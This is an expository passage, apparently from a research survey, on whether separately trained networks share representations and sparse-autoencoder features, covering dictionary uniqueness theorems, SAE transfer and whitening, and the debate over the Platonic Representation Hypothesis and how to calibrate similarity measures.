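If two networks make identical predictions over enough outputs, an invertible linear map A converts one network's representation into the other's. The second half of the argument is that the two representations then decompose into the same sparse features. This holds exactly under ideal conditions, which trained networks and SAEs only partly meet.

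### Sparse codes under a linear map

Let s(x) be the list of feature strengths for an input x, nearly all of them zero. Let the columns of D be network 2's feature directions, so that f₂(x) = D s(x). If f₁(x) = A f₂(x), then

f₁(x) = A(D s(x)) = (AD) s(x)

The code s(x) is the same in both networks, and only the dictionary differs, changing from D to AD. A feature that is active on photographs of dogs in network 2 is active on the same photographs in network 1, but its direction is different.

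The map from the cat, dog and truck example turns a vector (x, y) into (2x, x + y). Suppose network 2 has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). In network 1 they become (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). A photograph that activates only the first feature, at strength 3, is (3, 0) in network 2 and (6, 3) in network 1. Since (6, 3) is three times (2, 1), the feature has strength 3 in both networks. The first two features are perpendicular in network 2 but have a cosine of 0.45 in network 1. Angles between features can therefore differ in two networks with identical codes, so activation correlation tests this argument more directly.

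The SAE can be transferred as well. If W is the encoder for network 2, then WA⁻¹ computes the same scores from network 1's representations, so TopK keeps the same features. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this to move SAEs from small language models to larger ones of the same family. They fitted a linear map with a constant shift in each direction, then multiplied the encoder by the map from the larger model to the smaller one and the decoder by the map back. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions, which confines the transferred features to a subspace of the larger space. On Pythia-160m, training that started from a transferred SAE took 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach a high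 level of explained variance. The models in each pair share their objective, their training text and most of their design, so the result supports the formula but does not identify the cause of the match.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

AD is one sparse dictionary for network 1, but an SAE trained on that network might find another. Without sparsity there would be infinitely many alternatives, because for any invertible matrix Q, the dictionary DQ and the code Q⁻¹s give the same sum as D and s. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the loss of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, stays the same when Q is a rotation. A sparse model does not have this freedom, because rotation usually destroys sparsity. For example, rotating the code (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.1, 2.1), which has two active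 features instead of one.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparsity can determine the dictionary. Their theorem assumes that at most k of the m features are active at once. The dictionary must also satisfy the *spark condition*, which means that two different k-sparse codes never produce the same vector. Equivalently, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent, so the space needs at least 2k dimensions if the dictionary has at least 2k entries. The samples must include every combination of k features, many times over and in different proportions. Any other dictionary of m entries that reproduces the samples exactly with k-sparse codes then equals the original, except for the order, scale and sign of the entries.

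The case k = 1 shows why. Every sample lies on one of m lines through the origin, and the spark condition ensures that no two lines coincide. Another dictionary that uses one entry per sample must therefore have one entry on each line. With k = 2, the samples lie on planes, and two planes that share a feature intersect along that feature's line. The proof for larger k repeats this step, intersecting subspaces until only lines remain.

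An invertible map preserves the spark condition, because if AD gave the same vector for two codes, D would too. So if the conditions hold in network 2, they also hold in network 1, and every exact k-sparse dictionary of the same size for network 1 is AD up to order and scale. Hillar and Sommer describe a comparable result from an experiment in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images to half their dimensions with a random matrix, then trained a sparse dictionary on the compressed data. The dictionary's entries looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, they recovered the striped edge detectors that sparse coding normally finds in images.

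The theorem requires far more samples than anyone could collect. With m = 4,096 and k = 32, typical values for a small SAE, even the version for randomly drawn codes, which needs fewer samples, requires more than 10⁸⁰. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with much less data than their bounds require. They also leave open when a learning algorithm will find the unique dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. The paper also shows that part of the dictionary is recoverable when the researcher allows too many entries. Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition in a space of 2k or more dimensions, but checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard,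 meaning that no efficient method is known.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. They generated data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. The researchers gave the TopK SAEs the correct number of features and the correct K, but nobody knows either number for a real network.

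### Joining the two halves

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine identifiability, superposition and sparse coding in one account. They suppose that a long, sparse list of N latents generates each input. A network trained to classify inputs recovers these latents up to a linear map, by the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues. The network has only M dimensions, fewer than N, so the latents overlap in superposition, and sparse coding then separates them. Recovery is possible with high probability if

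M > C·K log(N/K)

where K is the number of active latents and C is a constant. If C were 1, a million latents with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions, fewer than many language models have.

The two theorems do not fit together exactly, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The identifiability result assumes as many dimensions as latents, while superposition means having fewer dimensions than latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes this conflict. The result also places the latents on a sphere, where they are usually dense.

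A comparison between two networks can avoid this gap by using the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which does not involve latents. If one representation has a unique sparse dictionary, the other has the same dictionary transformed by the linear map between them, regardless of how the data were generated. But sparsity then becomes an assumption about the networks, because neither next-token prediction nor classification explicitly rewards it.

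### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive predictions from that assumption. They assume that a network's representation of every input is an exact sum of at most K directions out of M, with non-negative strengths. They also require that any two sufficiently sparse codes that differ substantially give substantially different vectors, which is a stronger form of the spark condition. They call the M features *atoms*.

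Their first theorem strengthens the uniqueness result. If the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K atoms, no exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K active features. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K active features on some input.

The second theorem matters more in practice, because real SAEs have too few entries and reconstruct imperfectly. Under this theorem, a dictionary of m entries still recovers the most common atoms if its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Recovery of an atom is guaranteed when the probability that it is active exceeds a constant times the combined probability of all atoms beyond the m most common. This guarantee can be weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m. For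 a dictionary of 131,072 entries, that number is about 360 times an unknown constant. The researchers' simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

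- Features in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, compared with at most 15 per cent of PCA directions.
- Large SAEs should recover both general features and their special cases. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

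The PCA comparison indicates that similar data alone do not explain the overlap. However, all three tests compare SAEs on the same network. They support the argument's premise that a network has a partly stable dictionary, but two networks could have stable dictionaries that differ from each other.

The researchers suggest that two different networks may represent an input x as A z(x) and A′ z(x), with the same code z(x). They compared SAEs of 131,072 entries on the two embedding models and found that about 11,000 features (8 per cent of the dictionary) matched with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) with at least 0.5. The shared features include quite specific ones, such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. The rest may differ because the networks differ or because the SAEs are unstable. Only a baseline that applies the same measure to SAEs trained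 on the same model with different seeds can separate these causes.

### The effect of variance

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact reconstruction, but a real SAE leaves some error. Because the loss adds up squared error, a feature with a large variance counts for more than one with a small variance, and a linear map can change which of the two has the larger variance.

Suppose network 1 represents two independent features on separate axes, with variances 4 and 1. Network 2 multiplies the first axis by 1/4 and the second by 4. Variance changes by the square of the factor, so the variances become 0.25 and 16. Network 2 can compensate in the weights that read from this layer and make exactly the same predictions. Now train an SAE with a single latent on each network:

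| | Average squared error if it keeps feature 1 | Average squared error if it keeps feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 16 | 0.25 |

With one latent each, the best SAE for network 1 keeps the first feature and the best SAE for network 2 keeps the second. The two dictionaries have nothing in common, even though the networks contain the same information and an exact linear map relates them. With two latents each, both SAEs could keep both features, and the dictionaries would agree. Real SAEs are more like the one-latent case, since they usually have too few latents for all the features and can use only K of them per input.

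The theory of atomic features largely avoids this problem by assumption. It gives every direction length 1 and requires the strengths of each atom to spread across the range from 0 to 1. All atoms then have comparable variance when active, so the theorem can rank them by how often they occur. A linear map that shrinks one feature a hundredfold breaks this condition, so the theorem could hold for one of two linearly equivalent networks and fail for the other.

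*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models studied. This direction comes from very large activations that help steer the model's attention and are mostly independent of the text. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A nearly perfect reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE comes close to the exact reconstruction that uniqueness requires. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the error in the remaining directions fell by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models they tested.

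A more general remedy is *whitening*, which rescales a representation so that every direction has a variance of 1. If two networks' representations differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, because no other linear map keeps the variance at 1 in every direction. Rotations and reflections don't change squared error, so applying the same transformation to the best SAE for one whitened network gives the best SAE for the other. In the two-feature example, whitening gives both features a variance of 1, so a single latent can keep either equally well. The difference between the networks no longer determines which feature the latent keeps, but the random seed still may.

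Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of classifiers that read a single SAE feature rose by about 7 per cent, while explained variance fell by about 5 per cent. They did not compare dictionaries across networks, and they undid the whitening before measuring reconstruction error, so the original variances still affected the loss. Removing that effect would require measuring the error on the whitened data. The drawback, they note, is that directions containing only noise also get equal weight.

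Unequal stretching also makes features harder to separate. Stretching a plane tenfold along its diagonal turns two perpendicular directions into a pair with a cosine of 0.98. They remain independent, so the spark condition survives, but a small error can now confuse one with the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that classical guarantees require directions with little overlap and that identifiability remains a persistent problem for SAEs. SAE encoders add to the difficulty because they compute each code in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this shortcut may help explain why dictionaries vary across random seeds despite the uniqueness theorems.

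Dhimoila and colleagues prove that translation and concept consistency are equivalent if each SAE reconstructs its representations exactly and no two codes decode to the same vector. An SAE with more entries than dimensions can satisfy the second condition only for sparse codes. In their experiments, training SAEs for one property did not reliably produce the other.

### Features that do not fit the model

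The argument also assumes that features add up linearly. Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image network by adding its representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum resembled the representation of a picture containing both, and this held reliably across ten such examples. Adding the pixels instead did not work. Additivity alone does not show that the features are sparse, or few enough to recover.

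The number of features grows quickly when order matters. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that a plain sum of "2", "1" and "7" cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. A network could have a separate feature for each pairing of an item with a position, but in natural language, the number of features needed to cover every word in every grammatical slot "seems hopelessly large". With 50,000 words and 20 slots, it would be a million. They propose that networks instead multiply a vector for the word with a vector for the slot. On simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, this model explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in embedding models and more than 60 per cent in language models. If they are right, linearly equivalent networks would still share this structure, but an SAE would find only some of the pairings,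 and not necessarily the same ones in each network.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that when K, the number of active features, is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features together even if their true directions are perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the best solution for a simplified SAE and finds that features which overlap with many others come out too weak or vanish. Since a linear map changes the overlaps, it may also change which features vanish.

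Hierarchical features violate the assumption that each feature sometimes occurs without the other. For example, "dog" and "cat" never occur without "pet", because every dog or cat is a pet. Peng and colleagues explain how what an SAE learns changes as it uses more entries for these features. With one entry, it learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" but has no entry for pets in general, which is called *feature splitting*. With three, it can recover all three features. In *feature absorption*, the SAE has an entry for the general feature, but that entry fails to activate where a more specific entry represents the general feature instead.

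The features for words starting with "a" in the Gemini SAEs followed this pattern. With 512 entries, one feature detected 96 per cent of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048 entries, the best feature for "a" detected only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, while another entry was specific to "ab". With 131,072 entries, the general feature detected 95 per cent and "ab" had its own entry. The effect disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs more active features. Two networks with the same hierarchy could therefore yield different features if their SAEs are at different stages of this process, which unequal variances could cause even in SAEs of the same size.

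Even when an SAE fully recovers a hierarchy of features, their directions are not unique. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, an SAE can subtract some of the "pet" direction from "dog" and raise the strength of "pet" on dogs to compensate. The sum stays the same, and so do the inputs on which each feature is active. Matching by direction might therefore miss a pair of corresponding "dog" features that matching by when features are active would find.

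A linear map can also distort curved features. For example, it can turn the circle of months into an ellipse, which is another reason two SAEs may split it differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such circles could also arise from correlated one-dimensional features, so they do not necessarily refute the linear model.

### What the argument predicts

Suppose two networks have the same inputs and targets, enough distinct outputs, and nearly the same predicted log ratios. A linear map fitted on some inputs should then convert the representation just before the output in one network into the corresponding representation in the other, with little error on new inputs. If an SAE is trained on each representation, the two SAEs' features should match one to one by activation, up to scale, about as often as features from two SAEs trained on the same network. Matches should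 be most frequent among features that are common and have a large variance in both networks. Measuring the SAE loss on whitened representations should increase the number of matches.

By this argument, networks trained on different tasks should share dictionaries only to the extent that a linear map still relates their representations. If the task changes while the data and architecture stay fixed, the map should fit less well and the features should overlap less.

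A serious counterexample to this argument would be two networks with the same task whose whitened representations match closely under a rotation, and whose SAEs are accurate and stable across seeds, but whose features match far less often than the seed baseline. The small part of the representation that the map misses would then contain many of the features that the SAEs find, which is possible because thousands of rare features can account for very little variance. A low CKA score, or a low cosine between unmapped features, would not be a counterexample.

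If networks trained for different tasks on the same data shared as many features as networks trained for the same task, the choice of task would explain little of the overlap. High overlap between two networks with the same objective does not show that the objective caused it, because the step from representations to dictionaries is the same whether the linear relation came from the objective, the data or the architecture.

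## The view that representations converge whatever the objective

The best-known rival to the shared-objective explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues suppose that there is one underlying world, which they label Z, and that photographs, captions and other data are partial records of it. They argue that a network must learn something about Z to model any of these records well, so larger networks trained on more data and more tasks should approach a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to the training data.

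*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. The modest one is that networks converge on the statistics of whatever process generates their observations. The strong one, which the paper considers unproven, is that they recover the structure of reality itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Even the modest reading conflicts with the shared-objective view, because it implies that networks with different objectives should come to resemble each other.

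### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues name three causes of convergence. One, the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, extends the contravariance principle from hard tasks to large numbers of tasks. Fewer representations can support a hundred tasks than ten, so networks that must perform more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Many modern objectives combine many tasks. Predicting the next token requires grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another, and masked reconstruction hides different patches each time.

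This argument is itself about objectives. If two networks each learn thousands of tasks, their tasks are likely to overlap, so they end up solving similar problems even if their loss functions have different names. The shared-objective view would predict convergence in that case too. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) brings the two views closer. It studies networks that predict how an environment will change, and attributes their similarity to their shared predictive objective.

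The *capacity hypothesis* assumes that an objective has a best representation. Small networks may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations, while larger ones can reach it. Huh and colleagues extend this to different objectives only "when different training objectives share similar minimizers", which is close to the shared-objective view. If two objectives have different minimisers, extra capacity could just as well make the networks' representations less alike.

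A large network can fit the same data in many ways, but training favours simple fits, partly through explicit penalties on the weights and partly through the learning process itself. In their *simplicity bias hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues expect this preference to be stronger in larger networks. This hypothesis depends least on similar objectives, but the simplest solutions to two tasks may still differ.

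In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how networks that never see the same data can converge. They generated pairs of artificial languages from hierarchies of rules. The languages in a pair shared their upper rules, which stand for meaning, but had different lower rules and vocabularies. Transformers trained separately on the two languages represented translated sentences similarly, most of all in the middle layers, and more so when the languages shared more rules. The best possible next-token predictor behaves the same way. It first infers the hidden variables behind the text, from the most concrete to the most abstract, then works back down to a prediction, so it reaches the shared variables halfway through.

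All of these transformers learned by next-token prediction. The results therefore show how structure in the data can produce similarity under one objective, but not whether a different objective would lead to the same hidden variables. Doshi and colleagues leave other kinds of training for future work.

### The co-occurrence argument

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which they can prove convergence. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and a camera or a writer turns each event into an observation. A contrastive network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which come from unrelated times. What it needs to know about observations a and b is how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their *pointwise mutual information*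 (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The loss is lowest when the dot product of the two representations equals the PMI up to a constant:

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

Suppose snow makes up 1 per cent of observations and sledges another 1 per cent. If they were unrelated, one pair in 10,000 would combine them. If one pair in 1,000 does, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3.

A second network learns from captions of the same events. Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, so each event has one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. The captions for snow and sledges then occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, and their PMI is also 2.3. The same holds for every pair, so the dot products in the two networks differ only by a constant. The constant cancels when computing distances from dot products, so every distance is the same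 in both networks and their linear CKA is 1.

Real observations are not one-to-one. A black-and-white photograph loses colour, and no photograph fully conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues themselves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the PMI table is the same for every type of input only because the proof assumes one-to-one observations. It adds that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The second objection is easier to answer, since the networks in the proof converge on a definite table of dot products that encodes the statistics.

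A more serious limitation for the dispute about objectives is that both networks in the proof minimise the same contrastive loss and differ only in the type of input. The result is therefore another case of a shared objective leading to a shared representation, and it does not apply to a classifier or a network trained by masked reconstruction.

A small study of colour does vary the objective. Huh and colleagues measured how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, relative to chance (their pointwise mutual information), and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high values were close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models, one trained by masked prediction and one by contrastive learning. All three arrangements resembled the layout of colours in human perception. The study illustrates the idea more than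 it tests it, because it used so few colours and rotated and scaled each arrangement to fit.

The proof is also only indirectly related to sparse features. If every distance is the same in two networks, their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, so they could have matching dictionaries. But Dhimoila and colleagues point out that dictionary learning also needs the assumption that the shared hidden variables are sparse, which the Platonic hypothesis does not include.

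### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues compared the representations of 78 image models and tested how many of 19 classification tasks each model could handle using its existing representation. Models that could handle most of the tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied much more. However, the training objective varied little across the models, because 60 of them were ResNets trained with contrastive losses on various sets of real and synthetic images. Of the other 18, one was untrained and 17 were vision transformers trained with a range of objectives, including classification, masked reconstruction, self-distillation and contrastive image-text training.

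They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, taking the highest mutual nearest-neighbour score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it agreed with the image models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, while unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

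CLIP models, which learn from captions, aligned more closely with language models than other image models did, but their alignment scores fell after further training on ImageNet classification. This is one of the few cases in the original data where the objective changes within a single network. The training images and labels also changed, so the drop is only suggestive evidence that the new objective reduced alignment.

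Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with many more images. As the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, for a photo of a car, the image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. They also found that the gain from using stronger language models levels off among recent models. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

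Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours are about 1 per cent of the original collection but less than a millionth of the largest one, so the score measures much finer agreement there. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, agreement remained stable.

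The score falls more for some pairs of models than for others as the image collection grows. Shi and colleagues measured it on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. A tenfold larger collection reduced the typical score by about 73 per cent for image-language pairs, 38 per cent for pairs of image models, and only 2 per cent for Pythia language models that differed in their random seed. The Pythia result shows that fine-grained agreement is possible, but those models shared their objective, data and architecture, so the comparison does not show which of the three matters most.

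### One formula for many objectives

"Different objectives" is a vague phrase, since many losses that look different have the same mathematical form. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, show that more than 23 methods minimise the same quantity, for some choice of two probability distributions:

loss = average over i of Σⱼ p(j|i) log [p(j|i) / q(j|i)]

The sum is the KL divergence from p to q. The target distribution p gives the probability that j counts as a neighbour of i, and the method normally fixes it in advance. The distribution q is the network's version, computed from its representations. Training moves q towards p. The neighbour can be another input, a label or a token:

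| Method | What p treats as the neighbours of an input |
|---|---|
| Classification with cross-entropy | The image's class label |
| Supervised contrastive learning | Other images of the same class |
| SimCLR, a contrastive image method | Altered copies of the same image |
| CLIP | The image's caption |
| Masked language modelling | Tokens that occur in the given context |
| t-SNE, a method for drawing data in two dimensions | Inputs that are close in the original data |

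These methods share a formula, but their objectives differ because they have different targets. CLIP and SimCLR use nearly the same q, based on dot products, but CLIP rewards a network for ignoring whatever captions omit, while SimCLR rewards it for ignoring whatever the alterations change. Agreement between networks therefore depends more on p than on the name of the loss.

Two methods can also share p and differ in q. Suppose p makes one neighbour ten times as likely as another, and the network places the likelier one at distance 0. If q falls off with distance d as exp(−d²), the second neighbour must be at a distance of about 1.5 to match p. If q falls off as 1/(1 + d²), as in t-SNE, the distance must be 3. Both networks still rank the neighbours in the same order.

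*Beyond I-Con* (2025) varies the remaining part of the formula by replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the difference between p and q. This can change the optimum only if the network cannot match p exactly, because every such measure is zero when the distributions are equal. Similarity between two networks with differently named losses is therefore weak evidence against the shared-objective view unless their targets are known to differ.

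### Which similarities survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues argue that the original evidence for convergence partly reflects the size of the networks. When two unrelated representations have many dimensions and the sample is small, some of their directions correlate by chance, which raises CKA. For example, two unrelated representations that each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions have an expected linear CKA of about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and a deeper network has more pairs.

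Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recompute the best score over all layers, and repeat this many times. The value τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models on the original 1,024 images. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. The researchers therefore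 propose a weaker *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, under which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two distinctions. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' *minimum spanning trees*, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. On the same number of model pairs, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.968.

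They then gave less credit to a shared link when the two networks disagreed about its length. If D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths after rescaling, the link counts for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t)

where a smaller t is stricter. A 10 per cent difference in length leaves a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. At these three settings, the local score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the global score 83, 35 and 6 per cent. Some decline is inevitable, because the weight can only reduce the score. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened, both locally and globally. You and colleagues found the same pattern in video and text models. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related and much less on the distances between them.

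Shi and colleagues dispute part of both accounts. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88 per cent of the shared links in their data. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. In nearly all pairs, there were more of the other shared links than chance would produce, but there was no clear increase with model size, so the evidence for global convergence is weaker than the 0.968 correlation suggests.

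Shi and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues take the best score over all layers before calibrating. The layer with the highest chance score then largely sets τ, even if the genuine similarity lies in another layer. Chance scores can also grow faster with model size than real scores do. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where real scores grew faster than chance scores, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. At a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. The LLaMA-1 evidence is slight because it covers only three model sizes.

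The trends also depend on how activations are processed and which layers are compared. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activations before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues omitted that step for the BLOOMZ family and compared middle layers, the correlation between similarity and model size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The finding that larger language models align more closely with image models is therefore less secure than its repetition across studies suggests, and it is still unclear whether global similarity grows with size.

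### What the objective and the training procedure each fix

Shi and colleagues propose that these studies disagree because they use different criteria of sameness, some stricter than others. Two networks that agree on all distances also agree on the order of those distances, and networks that agree on the order also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. In its idealised form, the Platonic hypothesis is that networks agree on distances, but the main evidence for it is about neighbours. Shi and colleagues also prove, in two simple models, that different parts of training determine which criteria separately trained networks meet.

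The first model is a linear autoencoder, which encodes an input x as Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. W can undo any stretching by E, so the loss does not determine the distances between encoded inputs. With one dimension, E and W are single numbers e and w, and any pair with ew = 1 reconstructs the input perfectly. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps e² − w² at its starting value. If that value is 1.5, training ends with e ≈ 1.41 and w ≈ 0.71. If it is −1.5, training ends with e ≈ 0.71 and w ≈ 1.41. In several dimensions, each run keeps its own pattern of stretching. Two runs from independent random starts then have a linear CKA below 1 with probability one, and more data does not remove the difference.

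Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does remove it. For a fixed product ew, the penalty e² + w² is smallest when e and w are equal in size, and in several dimensions the penalty likewise fixes all distances. The experimental results matched the theorem. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criteria for similar distances, CKA or neighbours at any finite sample size. With it, pairs reliably met all three from 4,096 training examples upwards. Runs with and without weight decay found the same subspace of the data, so the objective determined what the network encoded, while the training procedure determined how prominent each direction was. One could also call weight decay a change of objective, since it adds a term to the loss.

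The second model compares two contrastive losses on the same positive pairs. One is InfoNCE, and the other is the spectral contrastive loss, which has a different formula. As the data grow, a squared distance D in the InfoNCE network becomes

2(1 − exp(−D/(2t)))

in the spectral network, where t is the temperature, a constant that controls how strongly similarity affects which inputs pair up. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order survives, and with it every neighbour and every spanning tree, but the proportions change and CKA stays below 1. This result also limits the co-occurrence argument, because it shows that even a second contrastive loss on the same data need not lead to the same table of dot products.

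The theorem describes the pattern that Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues reported but does not seem to explain it. Shi and colleagues fitted the best order-preserving curve between the distances in real image and language models. In the typical pair, the curve accounted for at most about 0.1 per cent of the disagreement beyond what a straight line did. They also trained image networks on 500,000 pictures with the two contrastive losses, and all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours. These networks may be far from the optimum that the theorem assumes. In the idealised model, agreement on the full order of just eight inputs became reliable only at about 17 billion examples.

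### What would separate the two views

If representations converge whatever the objective, the gap in similarity between same-objective and different-objective pairs of networks should shrink as the networks improve, until it is no larger than the difference between two random seeds. If the objective is the main cause of similarity, the gap should level off or widen.

A suitable experiment would train networks of several sizes on the same images with the same architecture, and change only the targets. In I-Con's terms, it should change p, because changing q alone may affect distances without affecting which inputs belong together. For example, researchers could train one set of networks to give the same output for differently coloured copies of an image, and train another set without this requirement. General convergence would predict that large networks of both kinds come to represent colour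 similarly. The shared-objective view would predict that the first kind still discard colour, or discard it more completely as they get better at their task. The researchers would need to fix the layers, the preprocessing and the relative size of the neighbourhoods in advance, because each can change the trend considerably.

Such a result might not settle the matter, because Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis in ways that make it hard to refute. They expect convergence only among networks that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a network that predicts protein structure may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They also suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. A defender could reply that a network trained to ignore colour is not general enough to count. The defender would then be conceding that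 the objective affects the representation, and the remaining disagreement would be whether the broad objectives behind today's most capable networks still differ enough to matter. The comparison of 64 image models by Ciernik and colleagues suggests that they do, at least in vision.

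## Shared data and shared architecture as rival explanations

Networks that share an objective usually have other things in common. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and nearly all of them are transformers. Either the shared data or the shared architecture could make their representations similar, even if the objective contributed little.

### Geometry that follows from word counts

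If the data determine a representation, its shape should be predictable from the text alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, make such predictions for several shapes, including the circle of months. They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The vectors then depend on the table

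Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

whose entries are close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equals their entry in M.

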